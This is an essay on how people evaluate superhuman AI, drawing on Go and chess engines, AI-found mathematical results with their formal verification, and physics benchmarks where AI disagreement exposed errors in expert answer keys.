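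After the fifth game, Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) said that one of AlphaGo's early moves looked like a mistake but might have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won that game too, but the win doesn't show whether the move was good, because a strong player can win after a bad move. AlphaGo could certainly make mistakes, as its loss in the fourth game showed. A week earlier, most observers would probably have simply called the move a mistake.

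### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can learn more from a strong program if they can find out what concepts it has learned. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

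They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. These were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late. They then found and filtered concepts as follows:

1. AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. From the same starting position, take the line of play AlphaZero prefers, with positions z⁺, and a worse line it considered, with positions z⁻.
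2. Look for another list of numbers, v, that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step: v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.) Keep the entries of v as small as possible in total, so that most of them are zero. This v is a candidate concept. If AlphaZero seems to be avoiding something, reverse the inequality.
3. Find other positions where the same v separates good lines from worse ones. Use some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chooses the right move in such positions, and test it on the rest. Drop the concept if this student doesn't learn.
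4. Drop the concept if patterns from grandmasters' games can reproduce v as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games can.

The third step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every thousand.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The grandmasters received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

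| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 per cent correct. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to threaten a knight, and retreated to the grandmaster's square when Black attacked the bishop with a pawn. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. This trade was good for White only because the pawn had advanced, and would otherwise have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles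 for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. He described an idea from another of these puzzles as "not natural".

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and the results don't support a stronger claim. If teaching had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance of scores rising on at least eight of the ten concepts where they changed. The published standard error for the average improvement, 0.12 of a puzzle, looks too small, because the changes in score should give at least 0.3. The grandmasters may also have improved because they had learned to expect strange moves. The researchers ruled out general improvement for the student program by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, from which it learned less, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

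If the improvement is real, the grandmasters were able to use ideas that nobody could properly describe. Schut and colleagues describe some of the concepts but say that their descriptions may not capture them fully. A judge may therefore learn part of what a more capable mind knows from examples, even when neither of them can put it into words. The experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn from examples, because the researchers selected for concepts that were easy to teach. Many of the candidates they dropped were probably noise or old ideas, but some may have been good ideas that are hard to teach.

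### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo's moves made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Other professionals evidently wondered too. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined the first 60 moves of professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in total.

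Researchers scored each move in professional Go games with KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. They took the player's chance of winning after KataGo's choice, subtracted the chance after the player's own move, and subtracted that difference, in percentage points, from 100. If KataGo's move gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 49, the score is 97. The quality of professional play stayed roughly flat for 66 years, then began to climb in 2016 and 2017.

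After AlphaGo, players also tended to depart from known sequences of moves earlier. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence not seen before in their records. Before AlphaGo, this move scored on average about 0.6 points lower than other moves, once the researchers allowed for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.1 points, as professionals had become much better at choosing new moves.

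The professionals had probably learned something general. Memorising the computer's moves is the simplest explanation for their improvement, but it can't explain all of the evidence. Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and the rest still showed the improvement. It also appeared after move 20, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the computer's line.

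The evidence that AlphaGo and its successors caused the change is strong but indirect, since there was no comparison group of professionals without access to them. Using KataGo to evaluate play may also bias the results, because players who study with similar programs may pick up their habits and then score highly for playing in KataGo's style. KataGo's ability to beat anyone who disagrees with its evaluations makes this objection less serious.

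Shin and colleagues also noticed a slight improvement in the first ten moves during the 1980s, which later disappeared. They suggest that professionals may have found better openings and then dropped them because they didn't recognize that these were better. This is a guess based on a small change. If it is right, the players had no judge strong enough to tell them the openings were worth keeping.

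### Predicting weaker players

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether a chess program that can beat everyone can also predict what weaker players will do. They took games from the website Lichess, where the average rating was 1525, and sorted them by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. They then measured how often a program chose the move the person had played.

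"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" tested two chess programs far stronger than any person. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, and people usually weaken it by limiting how far ahead it looks. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, and researchers can get weaker versions by using copies saved earlier in its training. The paper also introduced Maia, a set of nine networks with a design like Leela's. Each learned to predict a person's next move from 12 million human games played at one skill level.

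| Program | Best match with human moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, from games at 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, from games at 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, from games at 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

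Every version of Maia predicted human moves better than every version of Stockfish and Leela at all nine skill levels, and each was most accurate for players near the level it had learned from. Weakening Stockfish did not make it play more like a human. Its strongest version predicted moves better than its weaker versions for players at almost every level, including quite weak ones.

A chess position usually has one best move, or a few, and players can miss it in many ways. Suppose the best move in some position is a sacrifice that 5 per cent of weak players find, while 60 per cent make an obvious capture. Stockfish would choose the sacrifice, so using its choice to predict a weak player's move would be right 5 per cent of the time. Someone who has watched weak players would predict the capture and be right 60 per cent of the time, even if he would never find the sacrifice himself. Limiting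 Stockfish's search doesn't help much, because its errors still differ from those of weak players. It still checks every reply within its range, so it won't overlook a simple threat on the far side of the board, as a tired beginner might.

Limiting Stockfish's search is a crude version of the adjustment for skill that simulation theorists describe, and it often made the engine's predictions worse. A good teacher presumably does better because she has seen many beginners' games. Maia has a similar advantage over Stockfish because it was trained on such games.

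Maia's advantage came from what it was trained to do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used a single design to play strongly and to predict human moves. Training it on a strong program's games added more than 100 rating points to Leela. The version trained on human games, Maia-3, predicts human moves better than any earlier program.

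On the same 884,049 positions, the original Maia predicted 51.6 per cent of players' moves, Maia-2 predicted 52.0 and Maia-3 predicted 57.1. Maia-2 is given only the current position, while Maia-3 is also given the previous seven, which show something of the player's plans. No program could get close to 100 per cent from the position and ratings alone, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves. Researchers have therefore begun to model individual players. An early method needed at least 5,000 of a player's games to improve accuracy by four or five percentage points, but the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) can work from about 20.

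*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine separate networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that a researcher can change the rating while keeping the position and the network fixed, so the same network can imitate a weak player or a strong one. A system that plays badly at one setting may therefore contain what it needs to play much better. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that Maia-3 relies on later stages of its processing when it imitates stronger players, and compared this with evidence that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise.

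Knowing the best move helps more in predicting a player who is good enough to find it. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) gave a network both Maia-3's predictions and Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 most likely moves. For people rated above 3000 in fast games, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. The gain was smaller for players in the 2900s and smaller still for those in the 2800s. Adding search to the original Maia had lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points, but the players' strength may not be the only reason for the difference between the two results. Carlson's network learned from human games how much weight to give Stockfish's evaluations, and he mostly didn't supply them for players below 2800.

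### What a clear winner settles

Observers knew that AlphaGo was built to win at Go, so when it made a strange move, they had to decide only whether the move helped it win. If an AI system gives a company strange advice, the company's managers also have to ask whether the system is optimizing for what they want. A good result by one measure may hide a bad one by another.

The rules also let KataGo return to a position from a 1950 game, play a different move and estimate what would have followed. A doctor who follows an AI system's surprising advice can't go back and treat the same patient without it, and may wait years to see how the treatment turned out. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check whether a new idea is useful there than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

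Every legal move is also visible to both players. The commentators who took move 37 for a mistake knew that AlphaGo could place a stone there, and misjudged only how good the move would be. A more capable scientist or strategist might choose an option that nobody else had thought of, and anyone judging the choice would have nothing to compare it with.

It is also unusually easy to judge weaker players in chess. Maia learned from more than 100 million online games, with a rating for each player and a record of every move. A teacher who wants to know how beginners misunderstand fractions has far fewer records, and they seldom show each step leading to a wrong answer.

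## Cases from mathematics and physics

A mathematician can often check a strange answer even if she could never have found it herself, whereas a doctor can't check one by rerunning a patient's illness. Since the middle of 2026, AI systems have solved many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so mathematicians have had to check many such answers.

### Checking and finding

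Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8051. A person who tries the prime numbers in order finds the first factor, 83, on the 23rd division. Anyone told that 8051 = 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication, without trusting whoever said so.

There is also a shortcut for factoring 8051. The number equals 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and a difference of two squares always factors the same way, here into (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Multiplying the factors confirms the answer but doesn't show whether whoever found them used the shortcut or did 23 divisions.

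Some answers are harder to check. Checking that 8053 is prime takes more than one multiplication, and the obvious method is to try dividing it by all 24 primes up to its square root. Computer scientists don't know how often finding an answer is really harder than checking it. Scott Aaronson, in *P vs. NP for Dummies*, calls P versus NP the biggest unsolved problem of theoretical computer science. Roughly, the question is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check also has a fast method for finding them. Most researchers think not, but nobody has proved it.

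### The Jacobian conjecture

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post. Alpöge credited the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample, and said a colleague, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question.

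The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, points very close together go to different places, so the map is reversible nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, and no two points go to the same place.

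Fable's map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can add fractions can check this. For the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the results are:

1. −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
2. −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
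3. 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The determinant must also be the same everywhere, and it is always −2. Confirming this by hand takes longer, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a short computer program that verifies the example. Even checking one random point would be convincing, because the determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18. If it weren't constant, and x, y and z were each chosen at random from a million different numbers, the chance of getting −2 would be at most 18 in a million.

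The mathematician Terence Tao wrote about the example the next day in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on What's new. He found it extremely quick to verify, but thought it looked like "a massive miracle" when written out like this. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but one of them have to vanish. (Tao's post gives 1,299 conditions, but there should be 1,329.) Each of the map's three parts has degree at most seven and therefore at most 120 coefficients, so at most 360 coefficients are available to satisfy those conditions. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force.

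Mathematicians had already begun to explain the example in terms of geometry, and Tao rewrote the explanation to remove as many miracles as he could. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can arise in three ways:

- (t − 1) times (t² − 5t + 6)
- (t − 2) times (t² − 4t + 3)
- (t − 3) times (t² − 3t + 2)

This is why the map sends three points to the same place. It is still reversible nearby, because a small change to the polynomials moves their roots only slightly. Someone who knows that the linear polynomial was close to t − 1 can tell which root of the product belongs to it.

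For this to refute the conjecture, the pairs of polynomials must also correspond exactly to points in ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves by calculation that they do, with the right restrictions, but says he doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen use simple properties to explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map, and leave explaining its coefficients as an open problem. Tao's calculation produces the coefficients, so whether they still need explaining depends on whether one accepts a calculation as an explanation.

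### Proofs that nobody can survey

Most theorems take longer to check than a sum of fractions. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions and checked these with a computer, whose work was too long for any person to go through in full.

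The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. They had always been able to survey a proof, following it from beginning to end and seeing that the conclusion must hold. They accepted the four-colour theorem partly because they believed that the computer and its program were reliable. They knew this only from experience, so on his view the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment.

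Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check that something is a proof, and isn't part of what makes it one. People also rely on experience when they trust their memory or their notes in a long calculation. And mathematicians often trust each other. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow admits in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he gave up on fully understanding the original proofs of some major theorems in his own field. He trusted their authors and others who had presumably read them. If people know only the theorems whose proofs they have surveyed, most mathematicians don't know many of the theorems they use. It seems better to say that they do know them, and that someone can also know a theorem from a computer's work, if there is good reason to trust it.

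A machine-checked proof gives a better reason to believe the four-colour theorem than Appel and Haken could. Its author, human or machine, writes every step in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, and the checker can be far simpler than whoever or whatever found it. Georges Gonthier completed such a proof in 2005, so people no longer had to trust the original program, though they still can't survey the proof.

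Researchers now often use a proof language called Lean. On the day the Jacobian counterexample was announced, others checked it in Lean. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies it independently in another system, Isabelle.

A formal proof has to include steps that people leave out. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a short, elegant theorem about algorithms that use randomness. One step needs n^k/2^n to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input. With k = 2 this is false when n is 2, 3 or 4, so short inputs need separate treatment, which a person writing on paper would probably skip. Another step is too obvious for people to mention but very complicated to write in Lean. A missing formal proof is therefore weak evidence that a theorem is doubtful.

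The checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. It would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. A person still has to read the statement, though this is usually much easier than reading the proof.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Fortnow once checked a proof without understanding it. When he started graduate school in 1985, his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a messy manuscript by Johan Håstad. Fortnow spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. But when Sipser asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow "had nothing". He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. He had known every concept he needed but had not grasped the plan of Håstad's proof, like Edward's child watching the chess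 game.

In 2026, researchers across a field went from accepting a result to understanding it in about a month. In the problem called 3-SAT, the task is to make n yes-or-no choices that together meet every condition on a list. A typical condition is "A is yes, or B is no, or C is yes". Checking a proposed set of choices is quick, but there are 2^n sets to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that there is a fixed number c greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps.

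Researchers have based their belief that certain problems have no fast algorithm partly on their own failure to find one. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), one of the bloggers publishes a two-year-old note on the reasons for this belief. The first reason he lists each time is that many people have tried and failed, which he grants is not mathematical evidence. Their failure suggests that the problem is hard, but less strongly if a more capable mind may try next.

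On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis, and released a Lean proof. For any c > 0, the model's algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. The website that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the paper "Human understanding: some parts".

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that did not achieve the best speed. Fortnow advised readers who wanted to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's. OpenAI also arranged for Ryan Williams and the two people who had proposed the hypothesis, Impagliazzo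 and Paturi, to verify and study its proof.

Within four weeks, a blogger with a doctorate in physics had outlined the argument for general readers (Siggy, 2026, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*). A week later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that needs no outside results. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions, but state that the main ideas behind their constructions are their own. People who had failed for decades to refute the hypothesis could evidently find new proofs once they knew it was false and had one refutation to study.

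In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked two things that the Lean proof couldn't settle. He confirmed that the formal statement was a correct version of the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound on the running time. He also worked out when the algorithm starts to save time. The fastest version tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The refutation is correct, but anyone who took it to mean that computers could now solve large 3-SAT problems faster would be badly mistaken about what the AI had achieved.

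Experts in other areas have also accepted results before studying them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen writes that he proved a weaker version of a theorem in 2016 and always intended to return to the full version. When OpenAI proved it, he presumed the proof was correct, partly because there was reportedly a Lean version. A month earlier, he had tried the problem on GPT-5.5, which made little progress. If he had judged what AI could do by that failure, he would have been wrong within weeks.

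### What people contribute

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect a set of points. If roads between three towns would cost 3, 4 and 6, the cheapest network uses the first two. To check a proposed network, it is enough to confirm that each road it leaves out costs at least as much as the most expensive road on the network's route between the same two towns. Here the unused road costs 6 and the most expensive road on the route costs 4, so the network passes.

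*Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* explains that researchers could check such a network in time proportional to the number of roads, without using randomness, but didn't know whether anyone could find one that fast by comparing costs. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one that fast. In a post that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

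That is a substantial part, because simplifying an argument requires seeing which steps matter, so the three of them presumably understand why the algorithm works. But their paper is no longer evidence that they could have invented it. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) also used AI for some of its proofs. Its authors released Lean files and took responsibility for the results. Readers can hold them responsible for the paper but may not learn from it how capable they are.

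This is awkward for universities, which choose staff largely by their papers. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) reports a proposal by a group of theorists to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test more carefully how well the candidate understands them, for instance in a blackboard talk. He suggests an AI interviewer could do some of the testing, though he suspects departments would feel queasy about it. The proposal in effect replaces judging who could have found a result with judging who can explain it.

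The proof about Yang–Mills theory needed a different kind of human judgement. Physicists use quantum versions of this theory to describe, among other things, the strong nuclear force. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, by Jaffe and Witten, sets out the mathematical problem, one of the seven that carry a million-dollar Millennium Prize. The theory had agreed with experiments for decades, but nobody had proved that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of the prize problem. OpenAI released a machine-checked proof of this in October 2026, for the theory without matter particles. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in November, in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, that a committee of five outside experts had accepted the proof.

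Experts were still useful after the machine check because the theorem is about whether a certain object exists, and somebody has to decide whether the object in the formal statement is the one physicists mean. In a statement by Michael Douglas, David Gross and colleagues, the committee also reported that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests, a fault that proof checkers do not check for.

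### How the system found it

A person can know that a result is true, and understand why, without knowing how the AI system found it. Tao's account of the Jacobian example explains why a map with these properties exists and gives a route by which a mathematician might have found it. Fable may have taken a different route, just as someone who factors 8051 may not have noticed that it equals 90² − 7².

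A system may leave a written record of how it found a result, but the record can be too long for anyone to follow. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input and 14 million tokens of output. Tokens are words or pieces of words, so this is perhaps ten million words, which would take about 700 hours to read at normal speed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes a result about fluid flow that OpenAI obtained with a group of 10,000 AI agents. Even a complete record of what a model wrote would omit the computation inside its network that determined each word.

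People can trust a proof without knowing how an AI found it. That knowledge matters more for predicting what the AI will do next. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that this was less than a tenth of the problems the AI had tried. Someone who understood how it found those solutions might be able to predict which of the others it will solve soon. Without that understanding, even a reader who follows the finished proofs has little to go on except the success rate.

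### Wrong answer keys

Physicists can't always ask for a proof. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Andrew Strominger, a theorist at Harvard, was unimpressed by his first experiences with ChatGPT because its clever-sounding answers didn't survive scrutiny. He later worked with an improved version on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* (2026) reports that the resulting formula works for any number of gluons and passed all the researchers' checks. Calculating the same quantity directly quickly becomes impractical as the number of gluons grows, so checks that don't require the direct calculation are useful.

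In other cases physicists compare an AI system's answer with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from experts in many areas of theoretical physics. A leading expert could typically solve one without AI in about a day or less. In one problem, an agent had to adapt a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. All the answers were numbers or lists of numbers that would be hard to guess, so the researchers could grade them without an AI judge, which could have made mistakes.

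OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers to those problems all turned out to be right.

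The remaining problem gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. The person who set it started from the equation, which the agent didn't have, and the intended solution also involved some play on the terms in the question. Astra's failure to solve it is therefore weak evidence about its ability in physics. Weaker agents made mistakes that would have been obvious to an expert, such as using the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler ones. It once took its starting data from a relevant paper instead of using the data specified in the question. So as systems improve, experts who check their work without an answer key will probably find the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

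Chandra and colleagues found the errors in the answer key only because Astra disagreed with it. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check. Two solvers working separately are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance, but both might rely on the same faulty formula in the literature. Some of the experts had also used AI tools on their own solutions, which could make shared mistakes more likely.

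*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, has had more serious problems with its answer key. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers had experts review a similar group of questions and estimated the rate at about 18 per cent.

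How the makers chose questions probably contributed to this. They kept questions that leading AI models had got wrong, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong if the official answer is mistaken. Suppose that 5 per cent of submitted questions have mistaken official answers, and that models correctly answer 80 per cent of the others. Of every 1,000 submissions, 190 sound questions and about 50 faulty ones would survive, so the share of faulty questions would rise from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent. Chandra and colleagues avoided this effect by keeping problems whether or not AI agents could solve them.

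Even a few wrong keys matter a great deal when the examinee is nearly perfect. Suppose that 3 per cent of an exam's keys are wrong, that the examinee is equally accurate on all the questions, and that his own mistakes never happen to match a wrong key. His score is then his true accuracy times 0.97:

| True accuracy | Score | Share of his "mistakes" that are really the key's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 3% |
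| 90% | 87.3% | 21% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 75% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

The wrong keys hardly matter for the weakest of these examinees. But the examinee with 99 per cent accuracy appears to make four times as many mistakes as he really does. Most of his apparent failures are the examiner's mistakes, so they are a poor guide to his weaknesses.

A perfect examinee scores 97 per cent on this exam because the key contains mistakes. A worse examinee can score higher by repeating those mistakes, as can also happen when an AI judge marks by its own answers. Any score above 97 per cent is therefore a sign that the examinee shares the examiner's errors.

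Chandra and colleagues' remedy was to recheck every question on which a strong examinee disagreed with the answer key. This takes little effort when there are few such questions, and it works as long as an expert who looks again can recognise the better answer. The experts in their study could, because they knew the methods and could repeat the calculation.

### Questions that have no key

Before a physicist can do a calculation with a definite answer, someone has to propose a theory, decide which questions about it are worth asking, and turn one of them into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues think current AI agents are much weaker at these earlier steps. In their experience, agents asked for new problems concentrate on details that a person might find uninteresting, and don't readily switch to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. They say they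 can't put numbers on these impressions, and that other researchers may have found otherwise.

They may well be right, but nobody can check this judgement the way they checked the calculations. Physicists broadly share a sense of which problems are interesting, though they are far from unanimous. If an agent proposes a problem that seems dull to all of them, it may be dull, or they may be unable to see why it matters. When Astra's answers differed from the experts' solutions, the experts redid the work and each time found that they had been wrong. The only way for them to find out that they were wrong about what is interesting is to let someone work on the problem, possibly for years.

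An idea is easier to appreciate once it has produced a result. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that experts called its method "clever" and "elegant", but they already had the proof. If the model had only suggested the approach, and trying it would have taken them a year, they would have had to judge it without knowing whether it would work.
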